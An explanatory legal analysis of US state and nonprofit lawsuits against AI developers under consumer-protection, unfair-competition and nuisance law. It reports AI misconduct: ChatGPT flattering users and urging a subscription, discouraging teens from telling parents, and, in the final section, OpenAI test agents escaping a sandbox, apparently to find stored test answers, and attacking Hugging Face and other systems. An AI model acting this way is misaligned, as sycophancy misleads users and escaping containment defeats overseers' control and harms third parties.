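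Florida's design claims focus on sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with and flatter the user, and on a memory feature that OpenAI turned on by default. OpenAI has admitted that an update to GPT-4o made the model "overly supportive but disingenuous". Florida also describes how ChatGPT persuaded Allan Brooks, a Canadian who had not finished high school, that he had made a mathematical breakthrough. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, examined the chats and found that ChatGPT had agreed with Brooks in 86% of its messages and flattered him in 91%. ChatGPT also told Brooks that he needed a paid subscription to develop the theory, and he bought one. Buying something because of a false statement is an ordinary consumer injury, and Florida would have a very good test case if it could find a resident with the same experience.

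Florida's lawyers almost always treat designing and running the product, rather than giving a single answer, as the unlawful act. Nine of the ten unfair practices they list begin with "Designing, offering, and maintaining", including the one about a product in which tips on mass murder are readily available. Florida therefore doesn't need to show that anyone at OpenAI knew what the Florida State University gunman was planning, which is the weakest point of a criminal case.

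To meet the unfairness test, Florida must also show injury to consumers, and a student shot on campus may never have opened ChatGPT. Florida refers to "innocent bystanders" as well as consumers, but it is unclear whether the act protects them. The act's exclusion for claims of personal injury or death is another obstacle. Florida can reply that it wants penalties and court orders, not compensation for anyone's death, but that reply is less convincing for the damages it also requests. The benefits of a chatbot that answers questions about guns or medicines will also count in OpenAI's favour, as will the availability of much of the same information in libraries.

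Florida does base one deception claim on the model's own words, arguing that ChatGPT's use of "I" and of emotional language falsely represents that it has human characteristics. The claim is stronger for children, because most adults know they are typing to software and regulators judge statements to children by what an ordinary child would understand. Florida can take some encouragement from Garcia v. Character Technologies, the private suit over a 14-year-old's suicide, in which the judge let a claim under the same Florida act go ahead in 2025. The parties settled before trial.

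To show that OpenAI should have known of the danger, Florida quotes the company's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, which warned that the model might give advice on committing crimes. The quotation proves that OpenAI knew, but it also helps the company by showing that it disclosed the weakness, if only in a document that few ordinary users would read.

OpenAI told the Washington Examiner that its products include protections for minors, such as a tool that predicts a user's age, a more protective version for anyone whose age is uncertain, and parental controls. Florida alleges that ChatGPT does not verify ages. Predicting age from behaviour is not verification, but a court weighing unfairness might not require identity documents, which would reduce every adult user's privacy.

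### The eight suits of October 2026

On October 14, 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI, each in its own courts. All of the attorneys general except Arizona's Kris Mayes are Republicans, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). By comparison, 42 attorneys general sued Meta in 2023.

Carolino (2026), in *OpenAI faces suits for harming kids in Iowa, Kansas, Nebraska, West Virginia*, reports that Iowa relies on its Consumer Fraud Act and Kansas on its Consumer Protection Act. Nebraska cites its Consumer Protection Act, its Uniform Deceptive Trade Practices Act and its Age-Appropriate Online Design Code Act. Legislators wrote the last of these in 2025, mainly with social media in mind, and it regulates features that keep children online. A design claim may therefore be easier to make under that act than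 under a general ban on unfairness. West Virginia and the other four states invoke their own consumer protection laws.

The states' core theory, like Florida's, is that OpenAI engineered ChatGPT to be agreeable and to imitate compassion, and that users who trust it then receive dangerous medical advice, encouragement for their delusions or help with violence. According to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026), Arizona alleges more specifically that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling parents, friends or the authorities. If transcripts confirm this, it would help show that parents could not reasonably have avoided the harm, since they would not have known about it.

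The states also cite events that happened after Florida filed its complaint. They accuse OpenAI of creating AI agents that hacked other companies and lied to users, and of misleading the public about its safety testing. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that some of the states want courts to restrict the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI can show they are aligned with human values. Idaho's lawyers write of "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse". A consumer protection statute normally lets a judge stop a practice that misleads or injures customers. Stopping work on a model that no customer has used would go much further, and the states would need to tie it closely to something OpenAI had told the public.

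*Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT* (Opsahl, 2026) reports that Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, quoted Altman telling Politico that people should put up with "some bad things happening" in return for what AI offers. Bird said that attorneys general "refuse to accept that". Altman's remark is close to the benefits defence in the unfairness test, which requires evidence of both harms and benefits. So far the evidence of harm consists mostly of individual tragedies. Iowa's petition cites lawsuits brought by others, including two by parents whose sons died.

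Some of the attorneys general's rhetoric goes beyond what the evidence is likely to support. West Virginia's JB McCuskey said that there were no guardrails for conversations about suicide or school shootings, yet even the widow suing over the Florida State University shooting acknowledges that ChatGPT gave the accused gunman a suicide hotline number. The states should be able to argue that OpenAI's safeguards fail too often, particularly in long conversations, without claiming that there are none.

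OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens, with stronger protections and parental controls, in August 2026. Fortune notes that all the states' allegations may concern incidents before that release. The new version doesn't affect penalties for past conduct, but a judge deciding whether to order new safeguards will want to know how it behaves. In October the watchdog group Common Sense Media said that some of the new protections didn't work as intended and urged OpenAI to restrict ChatGPT to adults until they did. In response to the suits, OpenAI cited its protections, which it called industry-leading, and asked for rules that apply to every AI company rather than one.

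Because the states filed separately, eight courts may rule on much the same facts under different statutes. OpenAI could win in Iowa and lose in Arizona, and no single judge can end all the cases. Alabama may also sue. *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), from the Alabama Attorney General's Office, describes a subpoena to find out whether the company broke the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act.

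### Pieces Technologies, Character.AI and Grok

In September 2024, Texas obtained the first settlement over a generative model's accuracy. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold hospitals software that gave doctors and nurses summaries of patients' conditions and treatment. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. Attorney General Ken Paxton concluded that the figure was probably inaccurate and might have misled the hospitals.

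The claim would have been hard to support even with an excellent product. Even if reviewers found no severe errors, they would need to check about 300,000 summaries to be 95% confident that the true rate was below one in 100,000. The figure also depends on who decides which errors are severe. Under the settlement, Pieces agreed to tell customers about known risks, and either to explain what its accuracy figures mean and how it calculates them or to hire an independent auditor. It paid no money and denied any wrongdoing. Texas challenged only the advertised figure, so it did not need to show that a bad summary had harmed a patient.

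Kentucky brought a much broader claim in January 2026, when it became the first state to sue Character.AI. Under the state's consumer protection and data privacy statutes, Attorney General Russell Coleman accused the company of presenting its chatbots as harmless entertainment while they exposed children to sexual conversations and encouraged self-harm. The company had already barred under-18s from open-ended conversations with its characters in November 2025, after the private suits. Much of Kentucky's case therefore concerns past conduct. Texas has been investigating Character.AI since 2024, and in 2025 it asked whether the company and Meta had deceptively marketed chatbots as mental health tools.

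Around the turn of 2026, X users had Grok edit photographs of women and children to undress them. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, about 23,000 of which appeared to show children. California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation on January 14 and two days later sent xAI a demand to stop. Thirty-five attorneys general wrote to the company that month.

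Baltimore sued xAI, X and SpaceX in March under its consumer protection ordinance. Like Florida, the city has to address harm to bystanders, because the woman in an edited photograph may never have used Grok. Claiming that the companies hid the risk from X's users avoids this problem, since those users post photographs of themselves. Unlike a wrong answer about medicine, an edited image can do harm without a false statement, because it injures the victim even if every viewer knows it is fake.

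### Advisories and warning letters

Before most of these suits, attorneys general had told companies that existing statutes covered AI. In April 2024, Massachusetts Attorney General Andrea Campbell issued an advisory on how chapter 93A, the state's main consumer protection law, applies to AI. It treats false claims about an AI system's reliability or safety as deceptive. It also warns against selling a system that works in testing but is not robust enough for real use, which comes close to a rule about model quality.

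California Attorney General Rob Bonta issued an advisory in January 2025 on how the state's existing laws on unfair competition, false advertising, civil rights and other matters apply to AI. He listed claims that companies may not make without a basis, such as that a system is accurate, outperforms humans or is free from bias. A separate advisory covered health care. EPIC, a privacy campaign group, puts the same view more bluntly in *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), writing that "No law has an AI exemption."

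An advisory gives an enforcer's interpretation of the law, which judges may reject. But advisories, like the letters attorneys general have sent directly to companies, make it harder for a company to claim it didn't know about a problem. In August 2025, 44 attorneys general warned OpenAI, Meta, xAI and other developers about sexual conversations between chatbots and children. The Iowa Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Demands Companies End Predatory AI Interactions with Kids* (2025) reports that the letter cited internal Meta documents allowing its assistants to flirt with children as young as eight. A second bipartisan letter, in December, asked for better safeguards for vulnerable users, according to the Iowa Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Continues Fight to Protect Children* (2025). In a state like Florida, where "should have known" is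 enough for a penalty, a letter describing the harm is valuable evidence against any recipient that changed nothing.

### What enforcers have obtained so far

The Pieces settlement, which required disclosures but no payment, is still the clearest legal result. Companies have also changed their products while under scrutiny from enforcers. xAI restricted Grok's editing of photographs of real people on the day Bonta announced his investigation, but regulators in several other countries were also pressing the company. OpenAI added protections for teenagers amid private lawsuits, letters and bad publicity, so it is hard to credit any one state with them.

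The large sums have come from social media companies. Fortune puts Meta's August settlement with nearly every state at $18 billion, slightly more than the figure California gave. Meta also agreed to add child-safety measures to Facebook and Instagram. The states had years of internal research from Meta, some of it public before they sued. They have much less from OpenAI, and discovery in nine or more state courts is the most likely way to get more.

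The first substantial ruling on Florida's theories may come on its request for a temporary injunction, because the state has to show that it is likely to win. A judge could bar OpenAI from making particular safety claims and leave the rest of the case for later. To restrict ChatGPT's answers, the judge would have to decide whether they count as OpenAI's trade practices.

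## How does California's unfair competition law turn other laws into claims against AI companies?

California's Unfair Competition Law forbids any "unlawful" business practice, and courts read that word as covering violations of nearly every other law. A plaintiff can therefore base a civil suit on a crime that only a prosecutor could charge, or on a licensing rule that normally only a state board enforces. The plaintiff must still show that the defendant broke the underlying law. Private plaintiffs must also show that they lost money or property themselves, and they can't win damages. In November 2026, four nonprofits used the Unfair Competition Law to ask a San Francisco judge to stop five AI developers from building anything more capable than the models they already have.

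### Unlawful, unfair or fraudulent

Section 17200 of the Business and Professions Code covers any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business act or practice". The three adjectives are alternatives, which lawyers call branches or prongs. A 1992 amendment added the word "act", so a single incident can be enough.

The leading account of the UCL's unlawful branch is *Cel-Tech v. Los Angeles Cellular* (1999), where the California Supreme Court explained that the UCL "borrows" violations of other laws and makes them actionable in their own right. The borrowed law can be federal, state or local, civil or criminal, and it doesn't need to give private people a right to sue. A year earlier, in *Stop Youth Addiction v. Lucky Stores*, the same court had let a private company sue a grocery chain under the UCL for selling cigarettes to minors, a crime under the Penal Code. In *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013),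 it let customers base UCL claims on a federal banking law even though Congress had repealed the section that allowed customers to sue.

A plaintiff can't use the UCL to borrow another law if the legislature has expressly permitted the conduct or expressly barred a claim over it. AI developers may argue that California accepted frontier development in 2025, when it passed a law requiring the largest developers to publish safety plans. But the court in *Cel-Tech* distinguished between permitting an activity and merely failing to forbid it, and a duty to publish a safety plan does not permit developers to run models that break into other people's computers.

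The unfair branch covers practices that break no law. Courts have not settled what makes such a practice unfair when the plaintiff is a consumer rather than a business rival. Some appeals courts weigh the harm to the victim against the defendant's reasons. Others require the plaintiff to tie the claim to a policy found in a particular constitutional provision, statute or regulation. A third group uses the federal injury test. The choice of test could decide an AI case. A plaintiff who objects to a chatbot that flatters lonely users has a fair argument under the balancing test, but may have nothing to cite if the court requires a policy found in a specific law.

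Under the fraudulent branch, a plaintiff must show that the practice is likely to deceive the public. Despite the word "fraudulent," the company need not have intended to deceive anyone. A private plaintiff must also show that he personally relied on the deception, as the California Supreme Court held in a 2009 case about tobacco advertising.

### From a bomb recipe to a civil claim

Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he is going to bomb a federal courthouse with people inside, asks how to wire a detonator, and gets a correct answer. Only federal prosecutors can bring a charge under section 842(p), the ban on weapons instruction. But a California plaintiff could sue the chatbot's maker under the UCL, arguing that the answer was an unlawful business act.

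Under the UCL, this plaintiff doesn't need a prosecutor to act, has to prove the violation only on the balance of probabilities, and has four years to sue. He still has to prove each element of section 842(p), as a prosecutor would in a criminal trial, including that the defendant knew what the man was planning. The UCL has no mental-state requirement of its own, and courts often describe it as a strict liability statute, but it doesn't remove the knowledge requirement in section 842(p). If nobody at the company knew of the plan, for example because nobody read the chat log, the company didn't violate section 842(p) and there is no violation to borrow.

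A careful plaintiff would therefore look for a law with a weaker mental-state requirement, or none. Many licensing rules apply regardless of intent, and public nuisance can rest on careless conduct. The plaintiff could also sue under the unfair branch over the release of a model that nobody had tested for such requests. That claim would not depend on what the company knew about any one user, but the judge would also weigh the chatbot's benefits.

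### The False Advertising Law and the Consumers Legal Remedies Act

Plaintiffs often plead two narrower California statutes alongside the UCL. One is the False Advertising Law, section 17500 of the same code, which forbids statements made to sell goods or services if the seller knows, or would know with reasonable care, that they are untrue or misleading. Any violation also violates the UCL, and a public prosecutor can collect penalties under both.

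The Consumers Legal Remedies Act, passed in 1970, prohibits more than two dozen sales practices. The prohibition most useful against AI companies covers claims that a product has characteristics or benefits it lacks. Only consumers can sue, meaning people who buy or lease goods or services for personal, family or household use, so people who use a free chatbot may not qualify. Companies can also argue that software is neither a "good", which the Act defines as something tangible, nor a "service". Federal judges in California have disagreed with each other on that point.

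| | Unfair Competition Law | False Advertising Law | Consumers Legal Remedies Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conduct covered | Any unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business act | Misleading statements made to sell something | Listed practices in consumer sales |
| Company's mental state | None, except what a borrowed law requires | Knew, or should have known with reasonable care | None for most of the list |
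| Who can sue | Public prosecutors, and people who lost money or property | The same | Consumers who suffered damage |
| What a private plaintiff can win | Injunction and restitution | Injunction and restitution | Those, plus damages, punitive damages and lawyers' fees |

Neither companion statute fits most chatbot answers, because a wrong answer about a medicine, for example, is not an attempt to sell anything. Both fit the company's marketing much better. A case like that of Allan Brooks, who bought a subscription after ChatGPT told him he needed one, might be an exception. A California user with the same experience could probably plead all three statutes, though OpenAI would deny that the chatbot's statements were OpenAI's own.

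### The Raine and Doe suits

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025, four months after their 16-year-old son, Adam, killed himself. They say ChatGPT discussed methods of suicide with him, offered to help write a note and discouraged him from talking to his family. According to their complaint, OpenAI's software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm. Most of their claims are for product liability and negligence, but one is a UCL claim that borrows two laws that work differently.

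One is section 401 of the Penal Code, which makes it a felony to deliberately aid, advise or encourage another person to commit suicide. In *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), the family of a 19-year-old who had shot himself while listening to Ozzy Osbourne's music sued the singer and his record company. The appeals court held that section 401 requires active and intentional participation in the events leading to a suicide, and that recording a song years earlier did not qualify. ChatGPT was involved much more directly, since it was answering Adam himself about his own death. The Raines' difficulty is proving that any encouragement was deliberate. They allege that OpenAI chose to weaken its rules on suicide conversations to keep users engaged. Proving this would show a deliberate decision about a product, which is not the same as deliberately encouraging a suicide.

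The other law forbids practising psychology without a licence. Unlike the first, it doesn't require deliberate harm, so the Raines don't need to find an employee who intended it. They do need to show that what ChatGPT did meets the statute's definition of psychotherapy, which involves using psychological methods "in a professional relationship" to change feelings or behaviour. A teenager who confides in ChatGPT every night may treat it as a therapist, but OpenAI will say that it never offered to be one. This looks like the stronger of the two borrowed laws for the Raines, though it raises the question of where therapy begins, because friends and self-help books also try to change how people feel.

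In November 2025 OpenAI denied responsibility, blaming Adam's misuse of the product and saying ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Even if the Raines win their UCL claim, the restitution would be tiny, because Adam paid $20 a month for only a few months. Any substantial compensation would come from their other claims. The main purpose of the UCL claim is to get an injunction requiring age checks, parental controls and an automatic end to conversations about self-harm.

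In a 2026 suit, a woman using the name Jane Doe says that her former partner became delusional during months of conversations with ChatGPT and then used it to stalk and harass her. According to her complaint, OpenAI ignored three warnings about him, including one from its own system, which had flagged his account over weapons capable of mass casualties. She asked for an urgent order requiring OpenAI to block him from ChatGPT, tell her if he tried to return and preserve his chats. Her lawyers said that OpenAI agreed to suspend his account but resisted her other requests.

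Her leading claim, negligent entrustment, suits those facts better than the UCL does, because she had warned OpenAI about a particular man. To claim an unlawful practice under the UCL, a person in her position would have to identify a law that OpenAI broke. California's criminal stalking law requires the stalker to act wilfully and maliciously, and a company doesn't commit that crime by suspecting that a customer is a stalker. She would have more success arguing that restoring a flagged account was unfair. No appellate court appears to have decided yet whether a chatbot's replies can be an unlawful practice under the UCL.

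### The nonprofits' case against five developers

Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, filed in San Francisco Superior Court on November 12, 2026, brings a UCL claim against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. The claim doesn't concern any particular user. The other plaintiffs include Public Citizen, a consumer group; Heat Initiative, an online child safety group; and the Alliance for Secure AI. Four days later, California's attorney general sued OpenAI alone. The attorney general can also seek civil penalties, as the title of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* indicates.

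Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the five practices that the nonprofits call unlawful:

- using AI systems to improve AI systems recursively
- developing artificial general intelligence or superintelligence, meaning AI that matches or far exceeds people at most mental work
- deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks
- deploying systems that hack other people's computers
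- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control

Only the fourth describes something that existing statutes plainly forbid. California and federal law both make unauthorised access to computers a crime, though it is disputed whether a company commits that crime when its agent acts without instructions. A claim about catastrophic risk could draw on the weapons statutes, but those require assistance, a threat or a plot, plus intent or knowledge. Releasing a model that might one day help someone make a pathogen does not meet those requirements. No California or federal statute bans recursive improvement or superintelligence.

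The nonprofits therefore depend heavily on public nuisance. California defines a nuisance as anything that harms health or obstructs the free use of property, and it is public if it affects a considerable number of people at once. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs accuse the companies of endangering public health and interfering with the use of property such as computer systems, which closely follows that definition. The plaintiffs don't have to identify a dangerous user or an employee who knew about one, but the interference must be both substantial and unreasonable, and a model still being trained in a data centre may not be interfering with anybody.

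The nonprofits begin with past incidents, describing the July attack on Hugging Face and alleging that agents tried to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library, got into an Australian government healthcare database, sent a false report to the Philadelphia police and bypassed a paywall to reach Georgia's vote-count data. The press reports they cite link all of these incidents to OpenAI's or Anthropic's models. A judge will want separate evidence against Google, Meta and SpaceX, because an accident at one company does not make its competitors' research a nuisance.

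Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, thinks the 63-page complaint is strongest on these incidents, but objects that the plaintiffs tend to treat not fully understanding a system as being unable to control it. Nobody can predict with complete certainty how an aircraft or a drug will behave either, and regulators allow both because the makers can test and monitor them. The objection is fair, but an aircraft maker has to satisfy a regulator before it carries passengers, and the nonprofits object partly because AI companies face no such requirement.

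### The executives' own warnings

Much of the nonprofits' argument consists of quotations from the defendants' leaders. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly" at about 25 percent. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, has spoken of "civilization destruction". A Google DeepMind paper discussed harms that could "permanently destroy humanity", and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta has acknowledged concerns about keeping control of superintelligence. The nonprofits also quote Sam Altman's 2015 remark that AI will "most likely lead to the end of the world" but that great companies will be created in the meantime.

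Some of these quotations are stronger evidence than others. Altman made his remark months before OpenAI was founded, so it is hardly an admission by the company. Musk gave his warning in 2023, before SpaceX had an AI business. The nonprofits' best evidence of this kind is a document that Anthropic, a defendant, filed with the securities regulator on November 10, 2026, two days before the suit. In it, the company formally stated that a catastrophic AI incident could cause more harm than the entire insurance industry may be able to cover. Anthropic will reply that companies selling shares must describe even remote risks and should not be punished for candour.

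AI executives' warnings could still matter a good deal to a nuisance claim. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court held paint companies responsible for a public nuisance because they had promoted lead paint for home interiors while knowing it was dangerous. The plaintiffs had to prove from old records what the companies knew, whereas AI companies' leaders have described the danger in interviews. But *ConAgra* concerned paint that was already poisoning children in their homes, while most of the executives' warnings are about systems that don't exist yet.

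The quotations also make it harder to argue that the companies hid a risk of human extinction that their chief executives have repeatedly mentioned on television. It therefore makes sense that the case Hetzscholdt describes is built on the unlawful and unfair branches.

### The order the nonprofits want

The plaintiffs ask for two bans, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026). One would stop the companies from developing or deploying systems more capable than the best they had on the day of the complaint. The other would stop them from letting AI systems autonomously conduct or direct research into more capable models. Hetzscholdt considers this injunction much harder to justify than the underlying safety concerns.

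The wording would be a problem even if the judge sympathised. A company that disobeys an injunction can be held in contempt, so the order has to state clearly what the company may not do. "More capable" has no agreed measure. A new model might be better at chemistry and worse at chess, and the order would need to specify whether an unreleased model counts towards the limit. Each company would also be held to its own current level, which would preserve the leaders' advantage over the other defendants while letting developers outside the suit overtake them. The ban on autonomous AI research is easier to define, since an inspector could check whether people are directing the work, and a court might find it easier to order.

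Where a company acts can also make a claim harder to bring. In *Sullivan v. Oracle* (2011), the California Supreme Court held that the UCL does not normally apply to conduct entirely outside the state. Google does much of its AI research in London, and SpaceX is based in Texas.

*OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), a Reuters story in Claims Journal, reports that Meta declined to comment on the suit and the other companies did not immediately respond. As of November 13, no defendant had filed a response and no court had ruled. OpenAI had already done part of what the nonprofits want. After Florida asked for an injunction in September, a spokesman said the company had paused training its most capable models until it had additional safeguards. OpenAI may argue that this leaves nothing for a judge to stop. Courts tend to distrust that argument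 when a defendant is free to start again, and OpenAI has said it will resume training.

The companies could also face the opposite accusation. Bot Mutiny mentions a separate suit alleging that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business illegally agreed to slow AI development.

### Lost money or property

Until 2004 anyone could sue under the UCL on behalf of the public without having been harmed. Some lawyers abused this, including a Beverly Hills firm that sued many small garages and restaurants over minor regulatory breaches and then asked for settlements. In November 2004 voters passed Proposition 64, which limits private suits to people who have suffered an injury in fact and "lost money or property" because of the challenged practice. Public prosecutors don't have to meet this test.

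The financial loss needed for standing can be small. In *Kwikset v. Superior Court* (2011), people who had bought locks wrongly labelled "Made in U.S.A." had standing because they would not otherwise have bought them. The court added that having to pay for something otherwise unnecessary can also count. By that reasoning, a stalking victim who had to change her locks could have standing even though she never paid OpenAI. Someone who used a free chatbot and was only frightened or misled probably lacks standing. Users have also argued, with mixed results, that their personal data is property that the company took from them.

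Nonprofits don't usually buy AI subscriptions in reliance on a safety promise, so these four need another way to establish standing, which *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023) provides. The Association, which represents doctors, objected to an Aetna policy that pressured doctors who referred patients outside the insurer's network. Its staff spent some 200 to 250 hours advising members and dealing with regulators. Aetna won in the lower courts on the ground that this was ordinary work for such a group. The California Supreme Court disagreed, holding that staff time has economic value and that an organisation has standing if it spends resources responding to a practice that threatens a genuine mission it already had. Resources spent on the lawsuit or preparing for it don't count.

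EconoTimes reports that Irreplaceable shifted resources from other work to address AI risks, and Swenson attributes the same claim to the plaintiffs as a group. The claim closely follows *Aetna*, but the companies can ask exactly what each group spent and which company's conduct made the spending necessary. The Association in *Aetna* could point to one policy of one insurer. A group that campaigns about AI in general may struggle to show that its costs came from, say, Meta's unlawful practices rather than from lawful AI development or news coverage. The Alliance for Secure AI has an additional problem, because AI risk is its whole purpose and the companies will say it would have spent the money anyway. Public Citizen is better placed, since it was a consumer group for decades before chatbots existed.

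In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that an organisation can't gain standing in federal court just by spending money. California's courts don't have to follow that rule, so the choice of a state court matters here.

Even if the nonprofits have standing, a rule about public nuisance may block their claim. The Civil Code lets a private person sue over a public nuisance only if it was "specially injurious" to that person, so the residents of a smoky town can't all sue the same factory. The nonprofits can reply that they are suing under the UCL, and that *Stop Youth Addiction* and *Rose* let a plaintiff borrow a law without having a right to sue under it. The companies will say that this would make the special-injury rule pointless. The precedents seem to favor the nonprofits, but neither case involved nuisance.

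### Injunctions and refunds only

A private UCL plaintiff can win an injunction and restitution, meaning the return of money that the defendant took from the plaintiff, but not damages, penalties or the company's profits. In *Korea Supply v. Lockheed Martin* (2003), a broker lost a commission of more than $30 million when a rival allegedly won a South Korean military contract with bribes and sexual favours. The California Supreme Court held that the broker couldn't recover the commission under the UCL because it had never owned that money. A judge decides UCL claims without a jury, even when the government seeks penalties.

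The UCL is therefore a poor source of compensation for people harmed by chatbots, but a useful way to change the product. It can also help them stay out of private arbitration, which many chatbot makers' terms require. In *McGill v. Citibank* (2017), the California Supreme Court refused to enforce a contract that would have stopped a customer from seeking, in any forum, an injunction that mainly benefits the public. An order to add safeguards for every teenage user arguably qualifies, but an order to ban one woman's stalker does not.

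The limit on monetary relief hardly affects the nonprofits, since the title of their complaint mentions only injunctive relief. But it does prevent them from getting a modest payment instead if the judge finds the injunction too drastic.

### Can a judge stop a harm that hasn't happened?

The UCL allows an injunction against anyone who "proposes to engage" in unfair competition, so a plaintiff doesn't have to wait for harm to occur. The nonprofits still have to prove that the proposed conduct would be unlawful or unfair, and for nuisance they must show that injury is probable, not merely possible. Lawyers in Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* urge caution about such suits.

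The closest California precedent may be *San Diego Gas & Electric v. Superior Court* (1996), in which a family feared that electromagnetic fields from the power lines beside their house would make them ill. The California Supreme Court rejected their nuisance claim, partly because the state's utilities regulator had found no adequate scientific basis for the fear, so a reasonable person would not have been seriously alarmed. The nonprofits can distinguish that case because the power company denied that its lines were dangerous, whereas Amodei puts the chance that things go very badly at one in four. The companies will say that such estimates are personal guesses covering everything from mass unemployment to war, and that none is the probability that a particular model will cause a particular injury.

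The past hacking incidents are a much stronger basis for a court order, and a judge who accepted them might grant something narrower than a freeze. For example, an order to keep agents off the open internet during tests would address an injury that has already occurred. Courts routinely order defendants not to repeat a wrong.

Courts may also decline to apply the UCL when a case would require them to decide complicated policy questions. In *Alvarado v. Selma Convalescent Hospital* (2007), a patient accused nursing homes of employing too few nurses, and the appeals court left the question to the state health department. In *Arce v. Kaiser* (2010), another appeals court let a case about autism treatment go ahead because the judge only had to interpret a statute. OpenAI made a related argument in a federal suit described in Scientific American's *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*,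 saying that regulating AI is a "political question" for Congress and the president.

The nonprofits can answer that nobody else is doing the job. On September 29, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a White House accord on superintelligence that asks companies to commission outside safety checks, but EconoTimes notes that it contains no mandatory timeline or sanction. No California agency licenses new models, so a judge has no expert regulator to defer to, unlike the court in *Alvarado*. The nonprofits' hacking claim is close to *Arce* because the judge would be applying an existing statute. No such statute covers their request to halt superintelligence research, so the judge would have to decide how much risk is acceptable and who should bear it, with five companies' entire research programmes at stake. The court in *Alvarado* declined to answer that kind of question.

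## Do these statutes reach AI agents that act without instructions?

A state can sue a company over something its AI agents did unprompted if the case rests on what people at the company promised or neglected to do. Computer crime laws are harder to use when an agent breaks into someone's servers, because a prosecutor has to prove that a person intended the break-in. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, took the first approach in November 2026, when he sued OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face.

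### What happened in July 2026

According to OpenAI's account in KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the company was testing how well its models could hack and had switched off the filters that normally block hacking. The agents escaped the sandbox, an isolated test environment, and broke into Hugging Face, apparently because the test's answers might be stored there. Bonta's lawyers say that about 1,200 agents took part in a message board and about 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face over two and a half days, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026). Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion by itself. OpenAI learned days later that its own agents were responsible.

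Consumer law fits these facts badly. Hugging Face was not a customer OpenAI had misled into buying something, OpenAI sold nothing in the test, and nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack another company. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes OpenAI as having "released" an experimental model. If OpenAI had released the model, a state could complain of a dangerous product on the market, but this was an internal test. Many state statutes cover only conduct in trade or commerce, and OpenAI can argue that an experiment is neither. The states' best reply is that OpenAI tests models to sell them.

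Bonta had to turn to older laws partly because California's frontier AI law did not require OpenAI to report the attack, as KQED explains.

### What California alleges

Bonta sued the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and the company it controls, OpenAI Group PBC, under the Unfair Competition Law (UCL) and for public nuisance.

California Attorney General Bonta's UCL claim relies heavily on what OpenAI told its customers and the public. According to his complaint, OpenAI assured them that it monitored its models robustly and tested them under strict control and constant oversight, in sandboxes strong enough to hold them. Bonta calls these statements misleading. He says that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that agents had already escaped and were misusing other people's resources, and that it lacked the continuous monitoring called for in its own published safety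 policy, the Preparedness Framework.

These assurances are more specific than a promise that a chatbot is "safe". But a sandbox failure doesn't prove that OpenAI lied when it called the sandbox secure. The state needs evidence that the assurances were wrong when OpenAI made them, such as a report of an earlier escape. OpenAI may also argue that people who subscribe to ChatGPT for help with spreadsheets don't care how it tests unreleased models. But business customers who give OpenAI's agents access to their systems probably do care whether the company can contain them.

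According to Bonta, OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Each incident could be an attack on another company or an agent entering a restricted part of OpenAI's own network, and the total doesn't show how many were of each kind. The complaint describes serious incidents both outside and inside OpenAI's network. In one, agents got into foreign government databases holding health information, and in another, a swarm of agents gained administrator-level access to critical OpenAI systems.

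Under the UCL's unfair branch, the wrongful conduct is running dangerous tests with known gaps in monitoring, regardless of what OpenAI said about them. The judge's choice among the competing tests of unfairness will matter. The federal injury test concerns harm to consumers, and Hugging Face was not a consumer of OpenAI's test. A judge who weighs the harm against OpenAI's reasons would have less difficulty finding the conduct unfair, because the burden of better monitoring is small next to the harm from an intrusion into a company that many developers depend on.

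The state wants an injunction, an order to abate the nuisance, the surrender of profits and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. A 2023 statute lets the attorney general claim a company's profits under the UCL. The profit from a test is hard to measure, so the state will probably have to argue that the testing shortcuts helped OpenAI bring products to market sooner. The penalties depend on how the judge counts violations. If each of 80 incidents is one violation, the two defendants together owe at most $400,000. If each of the roughly 17,600 actions that agents took against Hugging Face is a violation, the maximum is $88 million. Neither sum would hurt OpenAI much, and the injunction is the more serious threat.

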